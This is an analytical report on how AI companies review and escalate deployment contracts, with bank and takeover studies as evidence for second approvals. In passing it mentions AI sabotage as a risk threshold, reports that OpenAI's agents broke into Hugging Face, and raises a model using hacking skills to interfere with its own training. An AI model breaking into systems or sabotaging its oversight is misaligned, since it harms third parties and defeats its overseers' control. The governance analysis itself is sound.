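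One of Anthropic's risk thresholds depends partly on how customers use a model. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Such a system might commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies and later in governments. A contract that gave thousands of Claude agents access to a defence network could therefore matter under the policy even if Claude had not changed.

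Anthropic plans to respond to this risk by describing it, and its own monitoring, in its risk reports, which may come long after it signs a contract. A report can appear up to 30 days after the date it covers, and the next can follow six months later. If Anthropic signed a contract the day after the date a report covers, about seven months could pass before it had to account for the contract in a report. Anthropic also publishes extra analyses between reports, but only when it has a significantly more capable or more dangerous model.

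Some of the policy's general checks could apply to the contract review. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches, and the board hears about these reports every quarter. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The firm could check whether the officer reviewed major contracts, but not whether the officer judged them well. At least 200 employees must receive the full risk reports. Anthropic can remove information from the public version because of national security restrictions or obligations to third parties, so a deployment deal can limit what the public learns about it.

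### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no equivalent of Anthropic's contract review. It covers new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless OpenAI has already documented safeguards against the resulting risks. OpenAI sets these levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The framework counts only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

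The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, carries out the review. Staff first test the model and give the group the results. If the model has reached a dangerous level, they also submit a report on the planned safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision and can accept any risk that remains.

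OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without consulting the group, and the framework specifies that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. This arrangement prevents the group from delaying urgent decisions, including decisions to restrict a dangerous model, but also from delaying a deal that the chief executive wants to sign within days.

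OpenAI sets no minimum or maximum time for a review. It has a fast track for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly and the group has to examine a report urgently. An executive who wanted to sign a deal quickly would not need the fast track, because the rules also allow an ordinary review to be short.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can observe the process and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. Reversal works well for a model on OpenAI's own servers, because the company can withdraw it, but less well for a contract, because OpenAI may already be legally bound when the board acts. The company might then have to break the contract or negotiate a way out.

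In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law. For deployment decisions, the document refers readers to the 2025 framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach. It adds that, for models covered by EU law, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update its report if it has good reason to think its grounds for accepting them no longer hold, for example because a change in a model's use materially increases risk. A large contract could have that effect, but the document doesn't require OpenAI to finish the reassessment before signing.

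OpenAI may soon replace its 2025 framework, if it hasn't already. In August 2026, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising it. A day earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, had covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin also reported that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

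The rewrite followed a case in which a capability trigger worked. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the framework's highest level of danger for cyberattacks. Two weeks later the company concluded that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and it needed stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The tests caught a danger in the model itself, so they would miss one that comes from what a particular customer does with an ordinary model.

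### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other main companies' published rules are less specific about who decides. The best comparison is still the study Stelling and colleagues did at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They examined frameworks from 2025, which the companies may have changed since.

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, its term for dangerous levels of ability, as triggers. The company refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. If a model reaches one of these levels and poses a material risk to public safety, DeepMind aims to inform the appropriate government authorities.

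Microsoft gives designated senior executives authority over risk and retests its models at least every six months. It has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework doesn't clearly define the job. Its internal auditors' role may be limited to checking whether staff followed the procedure.

Meta assigns decisions to a particular leadership team. It commits to stop developing a model if safeguards fail, but only when the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The commitment might not apply if a rival's model could do the same damage.

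xAI is the vaguest of the four about how it decides whether to go ahead with a model. It writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in response to risks that are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves almost everything to its own judgement. Stelling and colleagues found no structured reporting of risks to its senior managers or board. This matters for deployment deals because xAI was among the first companies to accept the Pentagon's "all lawful" standard for classified work.

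| Company | What triggers review | Who reviews | Who decides | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (models) | Regular risk reports; significantly more capable models | Internal experts and other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Board, Trust, staff and public |
| Anthropic (contracts) | A "major" contract | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Not specified |
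| OpenAI | A deployment that may reach a dangerous capability level without documented safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board committee; public, for major deployments |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Not specified | Unnamed governance bodies | Possibly governments |
| Microsoft | Capability levels; new tests at least every six months | Not clearly specified | Designated senior executives | Public |
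| Meta | A model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Staff, with outside experts where relevant | A leadership team | Public, through model documentation |
| xAI | Risks that xAI considers material | Not specified | Not specified | Public, about the risks covered |

A gap in this table doesn't prove that a company has no rule. DeepMind describes its framework as an addition to Google's existing safety practices, and Microsoft places its own under wider corporate procedures. Large companies normally limit who can sign a contract of a given size, and their lawyers read important contracts before anyone signs. But companies rarely publish such rules, which usually deal with cost and legal liability. Someone following them could reject a contract because it exposed the company to lawsuits, but never be told to ask whether the customer's use was acceptable.

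### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The median was 20 percent on governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks them. Anthropic scored 49 percent on governance, OpenAI 35, Microsoft 25, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12.

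Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an executive risk officer, while OpenAI and seven other companies scored zero. For having an advisory committee, OpenAI scored 90 percent and Anthropic 10. Anthropic had therefore given one person considerable authority, while OpenAI had created a standing group with expertise but no power to stop anything. A company could have both, and a framework that combined the companies' best answers on each governance criterion would have scored 75 percent.

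The scores for escalation procedures measured how a company responds to incidents such as a security breach, not whether certain contracts must go to the board. A company could therefore earn full marks while letting its chief executive sign any contract alone. Nvidia scored 75 percent, partly because it commits to regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI scored 50 percent, while DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft scored 10 percent or less.

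The twelve companies did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Ten scored at least 50 percent, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft each scored 75 percent. They did much worse at assigning someone to challenge management. OpenAI scored 50 percent for its Safety Advisory Group, Anthropic scored 25 percent, and seven companies scored 10 percent or less. Outsiders can therefore learn much more about the formal decision process than about who would argue against a decision.

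These figures measure whether a written commitment exists, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. They also depend on the assessors' judgement. Anthropic's scores are for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite, which kept the Responsible Scaling Officer role. None of the governance criteria covers customer contracts, so the study can't show which company reviews its deals most carefully.

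### Which contracts would set off a review

Suppose the customs agency from the earlier example wants to use a model to pick out travellers for questioning. The model is already on sale to the public, and the agency would use the same version with the same safeguards.

At OpenAI, this contract would probably not go to the Safety Advisory Group, because it would not make the model better at designing weapons or attacking computers, and the company would already have documented its safeguards. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer would review the contract if it counted as major. But the officer would review it against a policy on catastrophic risk, and wrongly questioning thousands of travellers would not count as a catastrophe under that policy. Both companies could therefore follow their frameworks fully without anyone asking how often the model picks out innocent people.

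The answer could change if the agency asked for a different version. OpenAI's framework also applies to a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, if earlier reports no longer fit. OpenAI's examples are letting customers retrain the model, releasing its weights and adding major new features. A version that refused fewer requests might also qualify, because training a model to refuse is one of the safeguards OpenAI lists. A version on a closed network where OpenAI could not monitor its use might qualify too.

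The frameworks can therefore cover some contracts, and they are more likely to cover a deal that changes the model or weakens its safeguards than one that only changes what the model is used for. But someone still has to notice the change. If it isn't clear whether OpenAI's framework applies, its Safety Advisory Group decides, but OpenAI doesn't specify who must bring a contract to the group. The people who know most about a customer's plans usually work in sales and have the least reason to seek another review.

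There is a good argument for basing the rules on capabilities. A company that sells a model to the public has to assume that some users will be criminals. If its safeguards work against them, selling the same model to a customs agency should not make a biological attack more likely. Companies also have far too many customers for a safety group to study every contract, and most of those contracts are harmless.

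This argument works for weapons that a criminal might build with a model's help, but not for harm that depends on the customer's own power. An agency can legally detain people at a border and search government records on an entire population, which a stranger using ChatGPT can't do. Whether the agency should get the model therefore depends on what it plans to do and who supervises it.

The companies consider who the customer is mainly to decide who can safely have more access. OpenAI lists trust in particular users as a possible safeguard. It might rely on identity checks, an established relationship or a special usage policy to give trusted customers capabilities that others can't have. A government agency would qualify more easily than most customers.

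In October 2024, Anthropic described something closer to a review of the contract itself. It planned to vet partners who needed different safeguards, considering how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their intended use was. Anthropic (2026) kept this outline on its policy page but labelled it non-binding, and didn't say who would do the vetting or whether they could refuse a partner. The current policy still lets Anthropic exempt trusted users from some of its automatic filters.

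OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon shows what written rules can leave out. The agreement put OpenAI's models on classified networks for the first time, so there was a reasonable case for the Safety Advisory Group to review it. It is not publicly known whether the group did. Altman's memo mentioned "safety teams" but not the group. Even a thorough review under the framework would have focused on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-improving AI, while the public argument was about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

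The Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates," which would have changed how the model behaved and so given the group a stronger reason to step in.

### SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

Two sets of rules now give these frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk, including the internal governance practices that ensure it follows its own procedures. The law doesn't require a risk officer, an advisory group or a board vote, so each company can choose its own governance structure.

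Under California's SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. It is also unclear which promises the law covers. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so skipping the policy's contract review might not break the law. OpenAI's official framework for California, the Frontier Governance Framework, refers readers elsewhere for details of how the company decides on deployments. It is uncertain whether a court would treat those details as part of the framework.

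SB 53 is also mostly about disasters. According to OpenAI's summary, the harms it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. This exclusion matters a great deal for military deals because the Pentagon has asked its suppliers to allow "all lawful uses". If the Pentagon acts lawfully, much of what it does with a model falls outside the risks SB 53 covers.

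Signing the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing severe risks and assign responsibility for those risks within the company. At OpenAI, the board of its Irish subsidiary is responsible for overseeing them for EU purposes. This gives a second board a formal role, but not a vote on each contract.

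The European rules affect contracts more directly than the Californian ones because a change in how people use a model can require a new assessment. If a company sold an approved model to run a country's power grid, for example, it might have to reassess whether the risk was acceptable. But the company would assess the model and its safeguards, and no regulator would have to approve the contract. The AI Act also doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which excludes many of the deals that are hardest to reverse.

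Neither set of rules therefore requires a company to review individual contracts before signing them. A company that wanted to bind itself could still use the California law by writing a compulsory contract review into its official framework, limited to the catastrophic risks the law covers. Skipping the review could then lead to a fine. A $1 million fine would not deter a company from taking a $200 million award, but state investigators could ask for evidence that the review had taken place, and an executive who had skipped it would have to explain why in writing.

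## Sign-off by a safety team or risk officer

The companies' published frameworks rarely give anyone the power to stop a contract. Nobody has measured whether such a power changes which deals an AI company signs, or on what terms. The best evidence comes from a bank that required a second approval for some mortgages and let the employees who arranged the others approve them on their own.

### A second approval at a bank

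Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied about 75,000 mortgage applications. They came from a major European bank between 2008 and 2011, according to Berg's 2014 working paper. A loan officer entered the applicants' income, debts and details of the home they wanted to buy. The bank's software turned these into a rating and calculated the loan as a percentage of the home's value. The loan officer could approve the safer applications alone. About 11 percent were riskier and needed a risk manager, who read the file and made the final decision, usually within a day or two.

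Loans that needed a risk manager's approval defaulted slightly more often than the others (3.18 percent against 2.81 percent), but they were riskier to begin with. To measure the review's effect, Berg therefore had to estimate how often they would have defaulted without it.

From May 2009, for people borrowing 90 to 100 percent of a home's value, the bank required only the loan officer's approval if the applicant was rated 5, but also a risk manager's if the applicant was rated 6. Loans to applicants rated 6 defaulted less often, even though 6 is the worse rating and would normally mean slightly more defaults. Economists call a comparison of cases on either side of a cut-off a regression discontinuity design. The table uses figures from Berg's slides for a 2014 talk and counts defaults within two years.

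| Period | Who approved | Defaults, rating 5 | Defaults, rating 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2008 to April 2009 | Loan officer alone for both ratings | 9.36% | 14.15% |
| May 2009 to September 2011 | Risk manager as well for rating 6 | 4.36% | 2.54% |

After adjusting for the trend across ratings, Berg estimated that a risk manager's involvement cut the odds of default by about two-thirds. Defaults fell across the bank in the second period as the economy improved, but they fell much further among loans newly subject to review. Comparing the two declines gave a reduction of about 60 percent in the odds of default.

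Loan officers could have biased the comparison by changing an applicant's details until the software no longer required a second approval. Berg used the details they first entered to work out which applications should have gone to a risk manager. The estimated effect shrank only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, but became much less certain. The ratings are also whole numbers, so applicants on either side of the cut-off were less alike than in the best studies of this kind.

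### Same information, different incentives

The risk managers all worked in one city, never spoke to applicants and relied on documents the loan officers had collected, so they knew no more about the applicants than the loan officers did. But the bank rewarded loan officers for the volume of loans they made, while it paid risk managers a fixed salary and held them responsible if too many loans defaulted. In one case, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment, and nobody had included the cost. The risk manager rejected the application, whereas the loan officer had a reason to overlook the missing cost.

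Berg thinks this difference in incentives explains the result, and compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against making someone a saint. The main alternative explanation is that risk managers were more experienced. If so, they should have helped most when the loan officer was a novice, but Berg found no sign of that. They also didn't make a bigger difference with existing customers, whom a loan officer might want to keep happy. Relatively few loans defaulted, so these tests could have missed a moderate effect.

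Risk managers approved about 80 percent of the applications they saw. The bank expected them to accept a certain share, which kept them from protecting themselves by refusing everything. Suppose that applications near the cut-off would have defaulted 5 percent of the time without a review, and that refusing a fifth of them halved the rate. The refused applications would then have had a default rate of

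(5 − 0.8 × 2.5) / 0.2 = 15 percent.

That figure covers two years, so it is about 7.5 percent a year. The bank expected to recover roughly 69 percent of such a loan after a default, so it would have lost about 2.3 percent a year on these loans, more than its typical margin of 1 percent. By this rough estimate, the risk managers were right to refuse most of the loans they turned down.

The estimate assumes all the improvement came from refusals, but loan officers may also have prepared better applications because they knew someone would check them. Berg's slides similarly describe the devil's advocate as keeping standards up just by being there, even though the Church rarely rejected a candidate. A safety team that approves nearly every contract could be having the same effect or none, and we can't tell which from its approval rate alone.

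### Risk officers without the power to refuse

Berg studied individual loans, while Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) looked at whole banks in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They scored US bank holding companies on a risk management index, made up of six measures of the standing each bank gave its chief risk officer and the board's risk committee. The measures included the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's and how often the committee met. Their 2010 draft covered the 74 largest listed companies.

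Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which is the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a high score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk the next year.

Directors who dislike risk may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous investments, in which case their bank would have come through the crisis well even if the officer had done nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this by comparing each bank with itself over time and controlling for its earlier risk. This removes permanent differences between banks, but it doesn't rule out that a bank became more cautious and promoted its risk officer in the same year.

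The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a stricter test by requiring listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and then with banks just below the size limits. Neither the committees nor the officers reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that the officers increased it.

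The study could have missed a modest benefit, because few banks were close to the limits and the same law changed much else. Another explanation, which Ellul and Yerramilli had already raised, is that a bank can appoint a risk manager to satisfy its supervisors and give that person no real power. At the mortgage bank, loan officers needed a risk manager's agreement to grant certain loans. Dodd-Frank required someone to oversee risk in general, but it didn't require that person's consent for any particular transaction. Anthropic's review of major contracts looks more like the Dodd-Frank arrangement, because the company's policy doesn't make signing depend on the result.

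### When a second approval is worth having

A reviewer who can refuse a deal also needs some protection from the people who want it. At an AI company, the head of sales should not set the reviewer's pay or decide whether they keep their job. A study of the financial crisis by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board, but that simply having a risk committee made no difference.

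Reviewers of deployment deals also need more information and time than the mortgage bank's risk managers did. A mortgage file contains most of what matters, and a risk manager has seen hundreds like it, so a day is enough. A contract to put a model on a military network may be the first of its kind. The reviewer has to read the draft, find out what the customer plans to do and test the model on that task. If the reviewer sees the contract only after the chief executive has agreed to the main terms, there may be no time to do this.

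The mortgage bank's software also automatically applied a rule for which files needed a second approval. Loan officers had a reason to improve an applicant's rating, and sales staff at an AI company that reviews only "major" contracts have the same reason to keep a deal from being classed as major. It would be harder for them to avoid a rule based on facts they can't easily change, such as whether the customer is a police force or an army.

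Some such rule is necessary, because reviewing everything would be wasteful. Take the earlier example of a deal that brings the company 100 if it is good and costs it 120 if it is bad. Suppose a reviewer refuses 70 percent of bad deals but also, by mistake, 20 percent of good ones. If *b* is the probability that a deal is bad, the review saves an average of

0.7 × 120 × *b* = 84*b*

and costs

0.2 × 100 × (1 − *b*) = 20(1 − *b*).

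A review is worth having when *b* is above about 0.19. At the earlier figure of 0.4, a review raises the value of the deal from 12 to 33.6, but if only one deal in twenty is bad, it lowers the value from 89 to 74.2. A company that also counted 150 of harm to other people from each bad deal would want a review whenever *b* was above about 0.1. A company that ignores such harm will therefore review too few of its deals.

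### Reviews that stopped or delayed something

The clearest public examples of a review stopping an AI contract are several years old. In 2020 a financial firm asked Google Cloud for a system to help decide whom to lend to. Reuters reported in 2021 that a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee had already turned down three similar proposals, and it now ruled out all such work until someone solved the problem. The sales side had also wanted a general ruling. A clear refusal at least keeps sales staff from working for months on a deal the company will not sign.

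Reuters described similar decisions elsewhere. Google's company-wide panel held back new features for reading people's emotions, Microsoft restricted software that could imitate voices, and IBM turned down a client that wanted an advanced facial recognition system. Much of this information came from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had reason to pick cases that reflected well on them. It also dates from before ChatGPT, when fewer customers were competing for these products and the contracts were smaller. Google has since agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and it is not publicly known whether a committee like the one in 2020 reviewed that agreement.

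Under Microsoft's "sensitive uses" process, staff must report a project if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure someone physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. These triggers concern what a customer does with the technology, so they cover cases that the frontier safety frameworks leave out. A project for the customs agency that wants to pick out travellers for questioning would clearly meet the first trigger.

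In 2019 Microsoft's Brad Smith described a similar real case. A California law enforcement agency wanted to run a face scan whenever its officers stopped someone. Microsoft refused because the software made more mistakes with women and minorities, so officers would have held more innocent people from those groups for questioning.

Microsoft's sensitive uses team has received more than 900 submissions since 2019, including almost 300 in 2023, according to the company's 2024 transparency report. These totals indicate the team's workload, but not how many projects it refused or changed. A review before signing also can't cover what a customer does later. For example, Microsoft learned from journalists what an Israeli military unit was storing on its servers.

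In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, which the company had planned to release the following week, to allow more safety tests before a release that could not be undone. OpenAI's researchers trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's High level of danger, and OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than a month after the postponement. Altman had also postponed the model in June for a different reason, so the safety tests may not have been the only cause of the delay.

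On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then paused all internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

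On 1 September OpenAI judged that its new safeguards were good enough to release Astra, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Part of the delay also came from a two-week pause in some training, which OpenAI imposed because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the tougher security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

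OpenAI therefore followed its rules when doing so was expensive, which is better evidence than the rules themselves. But it hasn't said who ordered the pause or whether anyone argued against it. It also had strong reasons of its own to be careful, because its agents had attacked another business weeks earlier.

OpenAI also adopted a rule for when reviewers are unsure. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A company could treat contracts the same way, so that a deal waits until the reviewers have finished. Under such a rule, the February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon might have taken longer than a weekend, but the first published terms might have mentioned commercially purchased data.

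None of these recent delays involved a customer's contract. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, but its chief executive led those negotiations, and no public evidence suggests that a safety reviewer made the decision.

### Reviews that companies bypassed or squeezed

A company can require a second approval and still go ahead without it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times about the test in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed his account after the newspaper published it.

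The loan officer at the mortgage bank couldn't lend without the risk manager's decision, whereas Microsoft already had the model and could run it without asking anyone. The same problem arises whenever a customer or partner hosts the model, because the people who can switch it on may not work for the company whose approval they need. Both companies have since rewritten their safety rules, but a new rule helps only if someone controls access to the model until the review is over.

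A company can also keep the safety review but leave too little time for it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before its release that May. The company had sent out launch party invitations before the tests were complete. One employee said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tests took place, and no catastrophe followed. But a reviewer who finds a problem after the invitations have gone out must ask the company to cancel a public event, which is harder than asking for another week beforehand.

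The pressure continued in 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not very fair and that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous." OpenAI had automated some of the tests, so shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a few days might not be enough to find them.

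OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. That may have been reasonable, but OpenAI was deciding whether a model it wanted to release needed a report. A rating produced by software would have been harder to dispute.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was holding back its most capable model, Astra, for weeks, so the short tests of 2024 and 2025 don't represent all of its current practice. But Astra's danger was unusually easy to demonstrate, because it broke into a well-protected browser in OpenAI's tests. A reviewer worried about surveillance or wrongful detention can seldom point to such concrete evidence before a contract begins.

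### OpenAI's Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and worked on ways to contain them, in July 2026. Constantin reported that an OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, telling The Next Web that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". In both accounts, senior staff in different teams are responsible for different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team.

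Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the reorganisation would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. In July, OpenAI had also combined safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A spokesperson had already told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. By then, the preparedness team had lost two heads in less than a year.

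There is a good case for having evaluators work beside the people training a model. They can learn about a new ability weeks before a separate team would, and can suggest a change while it is still easy to make. Models are also much harder to assess than mortgage files, so someone who sees only the paperwork may not know what to test.

But the bank's risk managers improved decisions without having better information than the loan officers. If Berg is right, they did so because the bank didn't reward them for making loans. Integration can give OpenAI's evaluators more information while making them more dependent on colleagues who want to release the model. A specialist may hesitate to delay a project if the person leading it also decides on promotions.

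OpenAI could get most of both benefits if specialists worked inside the research teams but someone outside those teams set their pay and received their findings. Jain's role might provide this separation, but the merger of safety and research makes that less certain. The Safety Advisory Group is separate and could still challenge a release, though it depends on other staff for evidence. Constantin wrote that, with the work divided by subject, no single team "now holds the whole picture". This matters most for risks that cross subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to interfere with its own training.

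Reviewers also need to feel safe disagreeing. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said an investigation had found they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Both claims could be true, because even a justified dismissal can make other people more cautious about objecting, especially if they can't see the evidence behind it.

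### Harm that nobody records

The mortgage bank could find out whether its risk managers were doing any good, because it recorded every loan and knew after two years which borrowers had stopped paying. An AI company may never learn, for example, that its model led an official to question the wrong traveller. The traveller might not know that a model was involved, and the agency might not keep a record or tell the company. If the model runs on a classified network, the company may not be able to check for itself.

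This weakens the incentives that made the bank's system work. The bank blamed risk managers for defaults but also expected them to approve a certain share of loans, so they had reason to refuse bad loans and accept good ones. At an AI company, everyone can see that a reviewer has delayed a $200 million contract, but perhaps nobody will ever see the harm the delay prevented. The reviewer is likely to become too lenient over the years. After a public scandal, the same reviewer may refuse harmless deals, because the company will remember only the one that went wrong.

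A company can reduce the problem by deciding what it will count before it signs. The contract could require the customs agency to record how often officers question someone the model picked out and find nothing wrong, and to send the supplier the totals every month. The reviewer could write down an expected figure beforehand and compare it with the result. The count would still miss some innocent travellers, such as those whom officers wrongly believed they had caught. If a customer refuses to share even the totals, the reviewer can take that into account before anyone signs.

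## Which decisions go to the board, and whether that helps

A safety reviewer usually reports to the chief executive, directly or through other managers, and the chief executive may be the person who most wants the deal. Only the board of directors and, for a few decisions, the shareholders have authority over the chief executive. A company that wants a check on its chief executive therefore needs an escalation rule, which sets in advance which decisions must go to a higher level.

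Such a rule needs a threshold, because directors who meet a few times a year can't study every contract. Most companies base it on contract value. A department head might sign contracts worth up to $1 million and the chief executive up to $50 million, with the board deciding on anything larger. A company could also base it on risk, sending the board every contract with an armed force, or on novelty, sending it the first contract that puts a model on a network the company can't monitor. Contract value is the easiest to measure. Risk and novelty matter more to how dangerous a deployment deal is, but somebody has to judge them, and that person may not want the board to review the deal.

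Nobody has tested escalation rules at AI companies. The strongest evidence comes from British takeovers, where the larger deals had to go to the buyer's shareholders.

### A compulsory vote on large takeovers

Under the UK's listing rules, a company planning a takeover had to compare the target's assets, profits and capital with its own, and the price with its own market value. If any of these four ratios exceeded 25 percent, the company's shareholders had to approve the takeover. If the largest was between 5 and 25 percent, the company only had to announce the deal.

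Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, used this cut-off to study the vote's effect. They drew a random half of the takeovers by listed UK companies outside finance between 1992 and 2010. Removing deals that coincided with other company news left 1,264, of which 383 needed a vote. For each deal, they measured how the buyer's share price moved relative to the market in the three days around the announcement.

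The average deal with a vote made the buyer's shareholders $41.2 million richer, while the average deal without one cost them $3.9 million. But deals that needed a vote were also larger relative to the buyer, which might have affected their results regardless of the vote. So the researchers also compared deals close to the cut-off, where the price was between 15 and 35 percent of the buyer's market value.

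| | Vote required | No vote |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's average return, all deals | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Buyer's average return, deals near the cut-off | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Average premium over the share price of listed targets, near the cut-off | 33.3% | 52.5% |

A stricter regression discontinuity test combined all four ratios and used the 174 deals closest to the 25 percent cut-off. Returns again jumped there, but not at false cut-offs five percentage points to either side. Buyers just above and just below the real cut-off looked alike in size, debt and cash.

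The change in returns suggests that the votes were more than a formality, even though shareholders approved all 332 deals that reached one. Becht and colleagues think managers negotiated differently because they knew a vote was coming, and the lower premiums support this. Polo, Becht and Rossi add, in their 2019 research summary *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, that executives and their bankers could usually predict the result, and that top managers would have taken a defeat as a vote of no confidence.

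Suppose a takeover target is worth 100 to the buyer's shareholders and its owners would sell it for 80. The buyer's chief executive enjoys running a bigger company and would pay up to 120. If the two sides split the difference, the price is 100 and the buyer's shareholders gain nothing. If those shareholders have to approve the deal, the chief executive can't offer more than 100. The two sides then settle on 90, and the shareholders gain 10, so they have no reason to vote against it. The vote helps the chief executive bargain because the seller knows the limit is real.

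Executives sometimes misjudged their shareholders. In 2010 the insurer Prudential announced it would buy the Asian life insurance business of its American competitor AIG. Prudential's shares fell 22 percent in two days relative to the market, and a leading firm that advises shareholders on how to vote recommended rejecting the deal. Prudential tried to lower the price, AIG refused, and the deal collapsed before shareholders could vote on it.

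The study's three-day share prices show what investors expected, which may differ from how the takeovers turned out. The figures on premiums cover only listed targets, about one deal in eight, and the difference near the cut-off was only marginally significant. Companies above the cut-off also had to send shareholders a detailed document that the regulator had approved, so closer outside scrutiny may explain some of the benefit.

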